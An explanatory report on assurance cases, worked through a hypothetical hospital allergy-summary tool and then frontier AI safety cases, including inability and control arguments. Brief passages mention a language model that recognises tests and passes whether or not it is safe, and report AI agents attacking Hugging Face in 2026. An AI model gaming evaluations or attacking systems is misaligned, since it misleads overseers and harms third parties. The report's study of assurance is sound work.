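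The two subclaims do not guarantee the claim above them, even though their limits add up to 1 per 1,000. Some allergies might be recorded only in scanned letters from other hospitals, which the tool cannot read, so both subclaims could be true while the claim above them was false. The team closes this gap by adding a side-claim, a condition that the step depends on: "Every recorded drug allergy is in the allergy list or the notes." The step is now deductive, meaning that if the subclaims and the side-claim are true, the claim above them must be true. The side-claim needs its own support. If staff find allergies that are recorded only in scanned letters, the hospital has to type them into the record or stop using the tool for those patients.

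*CoDefeater* (2024) notes that steps in assurance cases are more often inductive than deductive, so the subclaims support the claim above without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby object that any gap in the reasoning may hide a safety flaw. Making a step deductive does not make its conclusion certain, since the side-claim that justifies the step may still be false. But it states the uncertainty explicitly, so a reviewer can find and challenge it.

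### From a measurement to a useful claim

The test report directly supports only the claim that version 1 omitted no allergy from 6,000 test summaries. Bloomfield and Rushby call this "something measured". The hospital needs what they call "something useful", in this case a claim about how often the tool will omit an allergy when doctors use it.

Two of the five steps, calculation and substitution, connect these claims. The calculation applies the 3/*n* rule. With no omissions in 6,000 summaries, the 95% upper limit on the omission rate is 3/6,000, or 0.5 per 1,000. The substitution then extends this result from the tested tool to the tool in the emergency department. It relies on a side-claim that the test records resemble the department's, that the testers marked the summaries against correct answers, and that the doctors are using the version the hospital tested.

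Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the danger of skipping this step with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its aircraft. Aircraft returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But the evidence came only from aircraft that had survived, so it supported the claim that an aircraft could survive heavy damage to its fuselage. Aircraft with the same damage to their engines had probably not come back, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where the survivors had fewer holes.

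### Doubts about the test

A defeater is a recorded doubt that, if true, would undermine part of the case. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that a claim is false, from an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to think the claim's support is inadequate. Fifty omissions in the first 1,000 summaries would rebut the hospital's top claim. Reviewers of the allergy case raise three undercutting defeaters, one for each part of the side-claim about the test.

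Once a reviewer attaches a defeater, the claims above it count as unsupported until somebody resolves it. They do not count as false, because a poor test does not show that the tool is unsafe.

One reviewer suspects that the test records were unrepresentative, perhaps because the testers chose short, tidy ones. The team replies that it drew the 6,000 records at random from all the department's records of patients with an allergy in the past year, and shows that they match the rest in length and number of allergies. This refutes the defeater, but only for last year's patients, so the team will have to check again if the department's records change.

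Another reviewer points out that the supplier has updated the language model since the test. This is true, and a test of the old model provides little evidence about the new one, so the defeater is sustained and the hospital has to change the case or the tool.

### A guard instead of more testing

The hospital could run a larger test. If it found no omissions in 60,000 summaries, the upper limit on the omission rate would be ten times lower. That limit would apply only to the version tested, so the hospital would have the same doubt after the next update.

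The hospital therefore changes the design. The model must now put allergies in a separate section of the summary, with one drug on each line. A guard, here a short rule-based program, compares this section with the allergy list in the record. If any entry is missing, the guard withholds the summary and sends the doctor to the full record.

The team can now make the much stronger claim that no doctor sees a summary missing an allergy on the list. Engineers can read the whole guard program and prove that it displays a summary only after matching every entry on the list. The proof covers every possible summary, including those from an untested model.

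Bloomfield and Rushby argue that analytic arguments like this are generally stronger than probabilistic ones. Their example is the unfounded fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. An engineer could calculate that a meltdown is very unlikely to bring the fuel into a dangerous arrangement, but showing that the core does not contain enough fissile material for a nuclear explosion is more convincing.

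The proof still depends on side-claims about the guard's surroundings. The guard must receive the complete, current allergy list, and doctors must be unable to open a summary that has not passed through the guard. If the list failed to load, a badly written guard might treat it as empty and approve every summary. The separate allergy section also matters, because a guard that searched the whole text for "penicillin" would accept the sentence "The patient has no allergy to penicillin". Engineers can check all these points with ordinary methods.

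The guard may also withhold good summaries, for instance when the model uses a drug's brand name and the list uses the generic one. This is safe, but if it happened often, doctors might press the hospital to loosen the matching rule.

The guard cannot check for allergies that appear only in the notes, because it has no list of them to compare with the summary. The claim about the notes therefore still depends on testing. The hospital requires the supplier to give notice of every update, and repeats the test before doctors use the new version. It might also add a statistical check like the one Bedi and colleagues developed, which marks probable omissions without retraining the model that writes the summaries. But such a check needs example records for calibration, so the hospital would again have to ask whether those records resemble those of its own patients.

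### A doubt that the hospital accepts

The remaining defeater is that the testers may have marked the summaries against wrong answers. They took the correct answers from the allergy list and from pharmacists, who read each test record and labelled the allergies they found in the notes. If the pharmacists and the model both missed the same allergy, the test would have counted that summary as correct.

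To see how often this might happen, another pharmacist rereads 1,000 of the records and finds two allergies that the labels missed. The tool had included both. With the guard in place, omissions of listed allergies should use up almost none of the limit of 1 per 1,000, and omissions from the notes at most 0.5, which leaves about 0.5 per 1,000. If the labels miss about two allergies per 1,000 records, the tool would have to omit at least a quarter of those for the total to reach the limit.

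Two examples cannot rule this out, especially since an allergy that is hard for a pharmacist to spot may also be hard for the model. The hospital accepts the doubt as a residual risk because its doctors must still ask patients about allergies before prescribing. Unconscious patients cannot answer, so the hospital also requires doctors to check the full record of any patient they cannot ask.

Bloomfield and Rushby allow developers to accept a doubt if they judge the flaw insignificant. Their standard for a finished case, indefeasibility, requires confidence that no remaining doubt would change the decision. Whether this case meets that standard is a matter of judgement, and a stricter reviewer could reasonably ask the hospital to have all 6,000 records reread first.

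*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons for each defeater, the assumptions behind its assessment and its potential impact, particularly when developers dismiss it. In this example, the important assumption is that doctors will keep asking about allergies. If they come to trust the summaries and stop asking, the hospital loses its reason for accepting the risk.

### The two common notations

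The structured safety case dates from the 1970s, and by the 1990s engineers had developed notations for drawing its argument. The two most common are Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which the British consultancy Adelard developed, and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). They use different names and shapes for similar parts.

| Part of the case | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|
| Statement to support | Claim (ellipse) | Goal (rectangle) |
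| Reasoning | Argument (rounded rectangle) | Strategy (parallelogram) |
| Supporting facts | Evidence (rectangle) | Solution (circle) |
| Conditions and background | Side-claim, or text attached to a claim | Context, assumption or justification |

GSN has six kinds of element and two kinds of connecting line, according to *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). One kind of line shows which goals and solutions support a goal, and the other attaches background information. A GSN author could put the emergency department in a context box beside the top goal, whereas a CAE author would put it in the wording of the claim or in a note. CAE can also be simpler, because Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* treats the argument box as optional when readers will easily understand how the evidence supports the claim.

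An engineer could draw the allergy case in either notation. The choice matters most for conditions such as "every recorded drug allergy is in the allergy list or the notes". In GSN, the engineer can enter this as an assumption without supporting it. In Assurance 2.0, which uses the CAE style, it is a side-claim that normally needs its own support, although the engineer may still leave it as an explicit assumption.

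### Keeping the case current

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend starting the case early in the design, when most of the evidence does not yet exist. Where a step is incomplete, the author adds a side-claim that amounts to "something missing here". This side-claim has no evidence, so it remains a visible gap until someone fills it. An early start would have helped the invented hospital. If it had separated listed allergies from those in the notes before it bought the tool, it would probably have seen that a simple program could check the list, and could have asked for the guard in the original contract.

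When the case is ready, assessors review it without repeating the developers' work, though they may order their own analyses. Their approval covers only the system and setting in the top claim. Few doctors will read a full assurance case, so Bloomfield and Rushby expect evaluators to write a short "sentencing statement" explaining to users why they can trust the system and under what conditions. In the allergy example, the statement would include the rule about unconscious patients.

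After approval, any change to the tool or its surroundings may invalidate part of the case. A new model version affects the claim about the notes. A new record system might store the allergy list somewhere the guard cannot find it, and moving the tool to a children's ward would change its environment. The hospital therefore needs to record which version each piece of evidence applies to. Software can trace which claims depend on a changed item, as Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) describe in *TIGARS*, a report on self-driving vehicles. People must still decide whether those claims hold. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that participants found confidence difficult to reassess when an argument changes.

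Everyday use also produces new evidence. Suppose the guard withholds 20 of the first 1,000 summaries because the model left out a listed allergy. The guard has protected those patients, but the model is performing much worse than it did in the test. The tool relies on the same model to include allergies mentioned in the notes, and no guard checks for those, so the hospital would have good reason to suspend it. The hospital would miss this warning if it recorded only the omissions that reached a doctor.

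Part of the hazard can remain after the hospital retires the tool, because old summaries may stay in patients' records. A doctor might open one years later, after the patient has developed another allergy. The hospital should delete these summaries or mark them outdated before it closes the case. It should also keep the case, including the refuted defeaters, because the team that builds the next tool will probably have some of the same doubts.

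## How an assurance case states the rigour behind each claim

The hospital's assurance case has to state how safe the summary tool is and how confident readers can be in that judgment. The safety claim is that the tool omits a recorded allergy from fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries. A hospital could write that claim after checking 50 summaries or 6,000, so readers can't tell from the claim alone how severely anyone has tested it.

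### Safety and confidence in safety

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare the two judgments to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun tomorrow, and 1 in 20 of their past predictions of sun were wrong, they can be about 95% confident in this one. The prediction is a claim about the weather, and the 95% is a measure of how reliable such predictions are.

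The distinction is easier to miss when the claim is itself a probability, as the hospital's is. Bloomfield and Rushby explain it with a coin. If you toss a fair coin 100 times, you can't predict exactly how many heads you will get. If you also don't know whether the coin is fair, you have a second uncertainty, which you could reduce by studying the coin. Similarly, the hospital can't predict which summary will omit an allergy, but it can reduce its uncertainty about how often this happens.

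If the hospital had tested 3,000 summaries instead of 6,000 and found no omissions, its confidence would depend on the limit it claimed. Assume it began by treating every possible omission rate as equally likely (a uniform prior). After *n* tests without an omission, the probability that the rate is above a limit *y* is then (1 − *y*)<sup>*n*+1</sup>. With 3,000 tests, this is about 5% for a limit of 1 in 1,000, 22% for 1 in 2,000, and 0.25% for 1 in 500. The hospital can therefore make a strong claim with moderate confidence or a weaker claim with high confidence, so a reader needs to know both the limit and the confidence.

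Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that when a decision depends on a number, the claim should include it, so that the argument has to support it. The limit of 1 in 1,000 belongs in the claim. Confidence in the claim is a judgment about the whole argument, and engineers have several ways of stating it.

### Grades attached to claims

The shortest way to state rigour is with a grade, such as the integrity level defined in the international standard ISO/IEC 15026-3. An integrity level is a claim with three parts: a limit on some property, the setting in which the limit applies, and how much uncertainty about it is acceptable. For the summary tool, a level might combine an omission rate below 1 in 1,000, use in this emergency department, and no more than 5% doubt. Whoever defines a level must also list what developers have to do to show they have reached it.

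The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven evaluation assurance levels. At EAL1, evaluators mainly test the product's functions. At EAL4 they also examine its design and some of its source code, and at EAL7 the developer has to verify the design with mathematical methods. A higher level means that evaluators examined the product more closely against the security claims its maker chose, so an EAL6 product isn't necessarily more secure than an EAL4 product.

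Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned EAL4 in 2002 against requirements that assumed a well-managed community of non-hostile users. The grade fairly reflected how thoroughly evaluators had checked those requirements, but it gave buyers little reason to expect that the system would withstand determined attackers on the internet.

A grade can also hide the reasoning that connects the work to the result. Standards such as IEC 61508 contain tables from which engineers choose safety measures for each integrity level. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that the standards don't specify how effective the software measures have to be. Engineers apply the target failure probabilities only to random hardware faults, and software faults are not random. An auditor can check that a team produced every required document, but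 the argument that those documents show the system is safe remains implicit. For example, if the tables are based on the assumption that safety functions are fairly simple, a team could follow every table for a complicated function without anyone noticing that the assumption had failed.

Adler and Klaes doubt that new tables could solve this problem for machine learning. A SIL 4 function that acts on demand should fail at most once in 10,000 demands. They estimate the error rate of common classification models at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. Newer models may do better, but someone would still have to show how much each measure reduces the errors. Adler and Klaes propose assurance cases instead, because these require a developer to argue that the chosen measures are sufficient for the particular system.

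If the argument for Level A software in aviation is compelling, the arguments for the lower levels must be less so, and Rushby (2017) asks what they lose and how much. At Levels A to C, for example, developers must write both high-level requirements, which state what the software should do, and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to program from. At Level D they need only the high-level ones, so a reviewer has to judge in one large step whether the code does what it should. An assurance case can show this as a side-claim with weaker support, whereas someone who sees only the letter D has to know the standard well to work it out.

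### How much a piece of evidence is worth

To rate evidence E for a claim C, Bloomfield and Rushby begin by asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, P(E|C), and how likely it would be if the claim were false, P(E|¬C). They do not begin with the obvious measure, how probable the evidence makes the claim, P(C|E), because prior belief in the claim can be enough to make it high.

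Measures that compare these probabilities are called confirmation measures. The simplest is the likelihood ratio, P(E|C)/P(E|¬C). Alan Turing and I. J. Good used its logarithm to weigh evidence when they were breaking codes in the Second World War. John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed dividing the difference between the two probabilities by their sum:

(P(E|C) − P(E|¬C)) / (P(E|C) + P(E|¬C))

The result lies between −1 and 1. It is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for evidence that hardly bears on the claim, and negative for evidence against it.

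Suppose the hospital can test either 3,000 summaries or 500, and the tool passes if the testers find no omissions. An excellent tool has a 95% chance of passing either test, because testers occasionally mark a good summary as wrong. A tool that omits an allergy from exactly 1 in 1,000 summaries just misses the hospital's limit. It would pass the 3,000-summary test about 5% of the time, since 0.999<sup>3000</sup> is about 0.05, but the 500-summary test about 60% of the time.

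| Test | P(E\|C) | P(E\|¬C) | Likelihood ratio | Kemeny-Oppenheim measure | Confidence after a pass, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 summaries | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.90 | 95% |
| 500 summaries | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.23 | 61% |

The hospital could truthfully report that a good tool nearly always passes the short test. That would sound reassuring, but an unsafe tool would often pass it too.

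*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a similar example with invented numbers. Correct software passes the tests 98.5% of the time, and incorrect software passes 33% of the time. Under the example's assumptions, a pass raises confidence that the software is correct only from about 98.5% to 99.5%.

They traced much of the weakness to the test oracle, which is how testers decide whether a result is right. When they required a specification that was easier to test against, incorrect software passed only 13% of the time. Confidence after a pass rose only from 99.5% to 99.85%, but the likelihood ratio rose from about 3 to about 7.5. A reader who saw only the final confidence would have missed the weakness and most of the improvement.

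Confirmation measures also help developers decide what evidence to look for next. If E<sub>1</sub> is the evidence they have and E<sub>2</sub> is new evidence, then

P(C|E<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub>) / P(C|E<sub>1</sub>) = P(E<sub>2</sub>|C, E<sub>1</sub>) / P(E<sub>2</sub>|E<sub>1</sub>)

New evidence therefore supports a claim most when it would be surprising given only the earlier evidence, but expected if the claim were also true. After 3,000 successful tests, nobody would be surprised if the tool passed a few hundred more of the same kind. The hospital would probably learn more by testing the tool on notes that pharmacists write to make the allergies easy to overlook.

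Strong evidence doesn't always make a claim probable. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, someone draws a card and reports that it is an ace, which is evidence that it is the ace of hearts. The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure for this evidence is 0.89, almost as high as for the test of 3,000 summaries, but the claim still has only a 25% chance of being true. The same evidence doesn't support the claim that the card is red, although the ace of hearts is red. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that each part of a compound claim needs its own support.

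P(E|¬C) is usually the hardest number to estimate, because a system can be unsafe in many ways. A language model that recognises tests might pass one whether or not it is safe in use, which would make P(E|C) and P(E|¬C) nearly equal. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgments such as "low" or "high" over exact figures, and these can be enough to identify worthless evidence. In one of their examples, engineers have checked a test oracle only against an earlier version of the system, and the requirements have since changed slightly. The check did not cover how the oracle handles the changed requirements, so its weight for the new version is zero.

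### Keeping doubts on the record

A weight applies to one piece of evidence, but readers also need to know about doubts elsewhere in the argument. In Assurance 2.0, a false subclaim or an unresolved doubt (a "defeater") leaves the claim above it unsupported rather than false. Reviewers can also attach a doubt to another doubt, so the hospital's reply about unrepresentative records stays in the case, where others can challenge it and later assessors with the same doubt can check whether it was adequate.

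Indefeasibility, Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for a finished case, also lets developers stop while doubts remain, provided they know what those doubts are, have made a conscious decision about each one, and are confident that no doubt they have overlooked would change the decision. Nobody can prove the last condition, because it concerns doubts that nobody has thought of. A claim of indefeasibility is therefore only as good as the search for doubts behind it, and readers need to know who searched and whether they wanted to find any. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a separate team to build a countercase, an argument that the main claim is false, which would need only one strong defeater to succeed.

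They also grade the doubts that developers decide to accept:

- A significant doubt poses too much risk by itself, so the developers have to remove it or reduce the risk.
- A minor doubt is acceptable alone, but many of them together might not be. Ten warnings that a person has judged harmless might be tolerable where a hundred would not.
- A group of minor doubts is manageable if their number and combined severity stay below the limit.
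- Negligible doubts are so trivial that even many of them don't matter.

A finished case may contain only manageable and negligible doubts.

In eliminative argumentation, engineers list the reasons why a system might be unsafe and try to eliminate each one. They can then report how many of these doubts they have eliminated, so "8|10" means eight out of ten. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed the method from an idea that Francis Bacon published in 1620, that people can support a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a successful use on the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from damage.

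The count is easy to understand, and it doesn't require anyone to invent a probability. The hospital scores 2|3 because it resolved two of the three doubts about its test and accepted the third. But every doubt counts equally, so the one unresolved doubt in a score of 9|10 might be trivial or fatal. A team that looks harder for doubts may also end up with a worse score than a team that stopped after finding three. Readers should therefore look at the doubts before the count.

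### Adding up doubts

Some developers express their confidence in a claim as a probability. Several such judgments can be combined cautiously by adding the doubts, where the doubt about a claim is the probability that it is false. If a claim follows from its subclaims, the doubt about it is at most the sum of the doubts about them. This holds however the doubts are related, because any overlap between them makes the true figure smaller.

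In the 3,000-test version of the allergy case, the hospital has 5% doubt about the limit of 1 in 1,000 because the test was finite. Suppose it also has 2% doubt about whether the test records were representative, 2% about whether the testers had the right answers, and 1% about whether doctors are using the version it tested. The total doubt is at most 10%.

Doubt adds up quickly as an argument gets longer. Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in a claim with seven supporting parts required about 99.3% confidence in each part.

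Bishop and colleagues showed in 2011 what such doubt could mean for the failure rate. If someone has doubt *x* that the probability of failure is at most *y*, the probability that the system fails on the next use could be as high as *x* + *y* − *xy*. This follows from two possibilities:

1. With probability 1 − *x*, the limit holds, and the system fails with probability *y* at most.
2. With probability *x*, the limit doesn't hold. In the worst case the system then always fails.

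Together these give (1 − *x*)*y* + *x*, or *x* + *y* − *xy*. For the hospital, *x* is 0.10 and *y* is 0.001, which gives about 0.101. The hospital set out to show that the tool omits an allergy from fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries, but given its doubts, the worst case is about 1 in 10.

Almost all of the 0.101 comes from the doubt. Halving the limit to 1 in 2,000 without adding any doubt would hardly change the worst case, while halving the doubt would lower it to about 0.051. More testing would help at first, since 6,000 tests would reduce the statistical doubt to about 0.25% and the worst case to about 0.053. But even a million tests of the same kind couldn't bring the worst case below 0.05, because they wouldn't reduce the other doubts.

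This calculation is deliberately harsh because it allows for a tool that omits every allergy, which doctors would soon notice. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a more flexible version, called a chain of confidence, in which people estimate the risk if the argument is wrong. If the hospital could show that even a bad tool would omit an allergy from no more than 1 in 50 summaries, the overall figure would be 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 3 in 1,000. This is much better than 1 in 10, but still about three times the limit.

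To meet the limit under the harsher rule, the hospital could try to show with 99.95% confidence that the omission rate is below 1 in 2,000. This would take about 15,000 tests without an omission and leave no room for any other doubt. For allergies on the list, the guard is more practical.

Good reasons for confidence in the design also make testing more informative. If people know nothing else about a system, *n* hours without a failure give it roughly a 50% chance of completing another *n*. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if people already have good grounds to be 95% confident that the system contains no critical faults, the same test result means it is likely to complete another 10*n*. The calculation uses conservative assumptions about the remaining 5%. But the developers have to justify the 95% from their design and analysis, because the tests can't establish that figure.

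### The dispute over putting numbers on confidence

Stating a risk as a number can prevent misunderstandings. Before the failed US-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, military planners gave the operation a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote the phrase later said he meant odds of about three to one against, but others read it as encouragement. Bloomfield and Rushby cite this case in favour of numbers, but they also cite the Challenger disaster as a warning about them, because NASA managers relied on numerical risk estimates that took too little account of the unknowns about the O-rings.

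Several researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in a whole assurance case. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 of these methods. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which model how the probability of one statement depends on others. Six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, which separate disbelief from lack of evidence, and one used weighted averages. The inventors had usually supported their methods with a single example that gave a plausible answer.

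Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the answers stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the 12 methods. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper overstates this finding by reporting implausible results for all 12. Only two methods had any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such techniques need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether a critical system may enter service.

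In one counterexample, developers argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety should collapse, but it falls only from about 90% to 86%. In another kind, 19 well-supported subclaims outweigh one with almost no support. Results can also depend on how someone divides the argument. If a method averages two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence, the result is 72.5%. Splitting the stronger subclaim into ten, each with 95% confidence, raises the result to 90.9% with no new evidence.

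Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these methods combine two tasks that Assurance 2.0 keeps separate. In Assurance 2.0, people first check that the argument is logically sound and resolve its defeaters, and only then calculate confidence. Nobody could accept a hazard list as complete with 0.01% confidence, so that argument would be rejected before the calculation. They call the example about splitting a subclaim contrived, because each smaller part would have less evidence and so should receive less confidence.

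The reply works well for very weak subclaims but less well for mediocre ones. If 19 subclaims have 99% confidence and one has 80%, a reviewer might accept them all as true, and their average would be just over 98%. Someone who looked at each figure would notice the 80%, but a manager who saw only the average would not.

Bloomfield and Rushby have also changed their own method. They used to recommend adding up the doubts about the subclaims, or multiplying the confidence in them, but no longer recommend either for general use, partly because neither calculation depends much on why an argument has several subclaims. Under the old rules, deleting a subclaim and all its evidence could raise the calculated confidence. Their new method uses different formulas for different relationships between subclaims. The table applies several formulas to three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

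| How the subclaims support the claim above | Calculation | Confidence in that claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they are related | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk, and the parts matter equally | Take the average | 85% |
| All address the same concerns, with complete overlap | Take the highest | 90% |
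| Each supports the claim in an independent way | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The result ranges from just over 50% to near certainty, depending only on the assumed relationship. A confidence figure is therefore of little use unless readers can see that assumption and the reasons for it.

The new method can also lower confidence in a claim when supporting evidence is added, which shouldn't happen. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing alone gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and analysis of the program alone gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. But the engineers are only 90% confident that they are independent, so the method multiplies 99.5% by 90% and gives 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone. This happens because the method treats a failure of independence as though it made both pieces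 of evidence worthless.

An assessor who sees this result can correct it by hand, and Bloomfield and Rushby don't ask anyone to base a decision on the total. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on software for building Assurance 2.0 cases, recommends using the numbers to compare arguments, judge leftover risks and find weak parts. The numbers seem well suited to these uses, because an error that affects two versions of an argument equally won't change which one looks stronger. But Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with derivations and worked examples. Graydon and Holloway asked for controlled experiments or historical studies, which would be much better evidence that the numbers help people judge real systems.

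### What practitioners use

Most practitioners seem to share these reservations. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real cases. They most often relied on peer review, searching for defeaters, and checklists, and they preferred qualitative methods to numerical ones. Barrett and colleagues note that no more than two of the 19 named Assurance 2.0, Bayesian networks or Dempster-Shafer theory. Nineteen people can't represent every industry, but there is a large gap between what researchers have proposed and what these practitioners use.

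Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, attribute the limited use of numerical methods to problems including subjective inputs, results that are hard to interpret and doubts about whether the methods can be trusted. They propose a language in which assessors describe their confidence in ordinary words, such as "high". The software represents each word as a fuzzy set, a range of values with blurred edges, and combines the sets using rules that people can read. This might make the calculation easier to question. However, they demonstrate it on one automotive example, and Graydon and Holloway found that a method can look sensible on its inventors' example and still fail on a slightly different one.

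### What a reader should find beside each claim

In an earlier report, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single attribute or measurement can capture confidence. A practical alternative is to record four things beside each important claim: the method used to support it, how much that method covered, who checked the work, and which doubts remain open. Navaie's rubric calls for some of the same information in research papers. For the allergy case, with its 6,000 tests and guard, the record might look like this.

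| Claim | Method | Coverage | Who checked | Open doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No doctor sees a summary that is missing an allergy on the list | Proof about the guard, and tests of its connections | Every possible summary, if the guard receives the complete list | An engineer who did not write the guard | Doctors may find a way to open a summary without the guard |
| Fewer than 0.5 in 1,000 summaries omit an allergy that is only in the notes | Test on randomly chosen records | 6,000 records from the past year and one version of the model | Pharmacists, one of whom reread 1,000 records | The correct answers may miss about 2 allergies per 1,000 records |
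| Every recorded allergy is on the list or in the notes | Search of scanned letters | 500 patients | Medical records staff | Some handwritten letters are illegible |
| Doctors ask patients about allergies before they prescribe | Written hospital policy | No observation of what doctors do | Nobody | Doctors may stop asking once they trust the tool |

Each entry lets a reader ask a specific question. A reader who sees "one version of the model" will want to know which version is running today, and one who sees that medical records staff checked the letters may ask whether the same staff scanned them. The people responsible for a more critical system should expect stronger entries, especially under "who checked". A check by a colleague of the author might be enough for a scheduling tool but not for the more critical system.

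The table also shows a problem that an overall confidence of 95% would have hidden. The hospital accepted the doubt about its test answers because doctors would still ask patients about allergies, but its only evidence that they do is a written policy. It could check this without much effort by observing a sample of consultations before the tool arrives and again a few months later.

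## Assurance cases written for AI systems

The hospital's summary tool does one task, so its team could define a dangerous mistake and count how often it happened. A frontier developer has to argue that a model is safe when people will use it for almost anything. Researchers began drafting safety cases for such models in 2024, mostly as templates or sketches. AI companies have since adopted the term for documents that help them decide whether to train or release a model.

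### The proposals of 2024

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, set out one of the first frameworks. A developer describes the AI system and its surroundings, chooses a period of deployment to argue about, and names the outcomes it must prevent. It then works out how each part of the system could contribute to those outcomes. Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds:

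- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, or if someone asked it to.
- Control: the model might be able to, but the safeguards around it would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could do it despite the safeguards, but it would not.
- Deference: AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the model to be safe.

Inability is the easiest of these arguments to check, because testers can see whether a model completes a task. But the argument stops holding as models improve. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which made it hard for the company to argue that such models were unable to do harm by hacking.

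Clymer and colleagues focused on decisions to deploy a model. Later in 2024, Buhl and colleagues wanted developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well, and they counted design, training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards as development. They placed this duty on the company that makes the frontier model, not on the firms that build products with it, although Bloomfield and Rushby expect those firms to do much of the hazard analysis.

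Both papers quickly became influential. Feakins and colleagues report that two international documents, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities, use the papers to define safety cases. Feakins and colleagues also report that none of the work they list on frontier safety cases had been formally peer reviewed, probably because the field moves so fast.

### A template for arguing that a model cannot help hackers

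In November 2024 researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI published *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which shows how a developer could argue that its model lacks dangerous hacking skills. Its top claim is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two claims support this:

- Even without safeguards, the model would not make attackers better at conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting.
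- The model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

The template supports the claim about conventional attacks in stages. The developer first lists risk models, which are accounts of who might use the model to attack whom, and how. For each risk model, the developer chooses proxy tasks that stand in for the real attack. It then decides how to run them, for instance with a person helping the model or with the model working alone, and reports the results.

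Suppose one risk model involves a novice who wants to break into a small company's network. A proxy task might be to find and exploit a known flaw in a practice network. If the AI model fails, the developer infers that it would be of little use to the novice. This inference depends on the practice network being no harder to break into than the real one. It also depends on the testers getting as much out of the AI model as an attacker would, since a model that fails with poor tools might succeed with better ones.

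Companies already used risk models, proxy tasks and evaluations, but they often did not state the reasoning that connects them. Writing it down gives critics something specific to challenge. The words "even without safeguards" also simplify the argument, because a developer that can show its model lacks the skill does not have to show that nobody can prompt the model to use it.

### What happened when researchers tried to measure confidence in it

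A developer could fill in the whole template and still leave an executive unsure how much to believe the top claim. Barrett and colleagues, in a taskforce run by Arcadia Impact, used the template to trial Assurance 2.0. They chose cyber misuse partly because people understand its risks relatively well, so they tested the method on one of the easier cases.

They examined whether the argument was logically sound, how strong its evidence was and which defeaters might undermine it. They then tried to estimate the probability that each of the argument's lowest-level claims was true. This was difficult because some of those claims concern the future, such as what attackers will manage to do with the model. A developer's staff could guess, but an outsider could not reproduce the guess and might not learn the reasons for it.

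Barrett and colleagues therefore adapted the Delphi method, in which experts usually give separate estimates, see one another's reasoning, and revise. In their version, language models play all the experts. Another team can more easily reproduce an estimate made this way and inspect the reasons the models give, but the estimate is not necessarily more accurate. Language models learn from much of the same text, so several may make the same mistakes, just as the separate teams in Knight and Leveson's experiment made errors on the same inputs. Barrett and colleagues say only that the approach is worth investigating further.

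Combining the estimates was a bigger problem, because even seven parts needed 99.3% confidence each to give 95% overall. With 95% confidence in each part, the overall figure would be only about 70%. A full case with 70 such parts would need about 99.93% for each. To justify even 99.3% confidence from their track record, forecasters would have to be wrong no more than seven times in 1,000 on comparable questions, and nobody has such a record for the misuse of new AI models.

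These figures assume that the argument needs every part and that the parts are independent. A developer might reach higher confidence by making several different arguments for the same claim. It could also make a weaker claim, for example that the chance of cyber misuse causing more than a stated number of deaths is below some percentage. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether any practical method could reach the confidence needed for catastrophic harms.

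Nobody has settled how much confidence is enough. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the standards that set the amount of assurance work for aircraft software, so each developer decides for itself.

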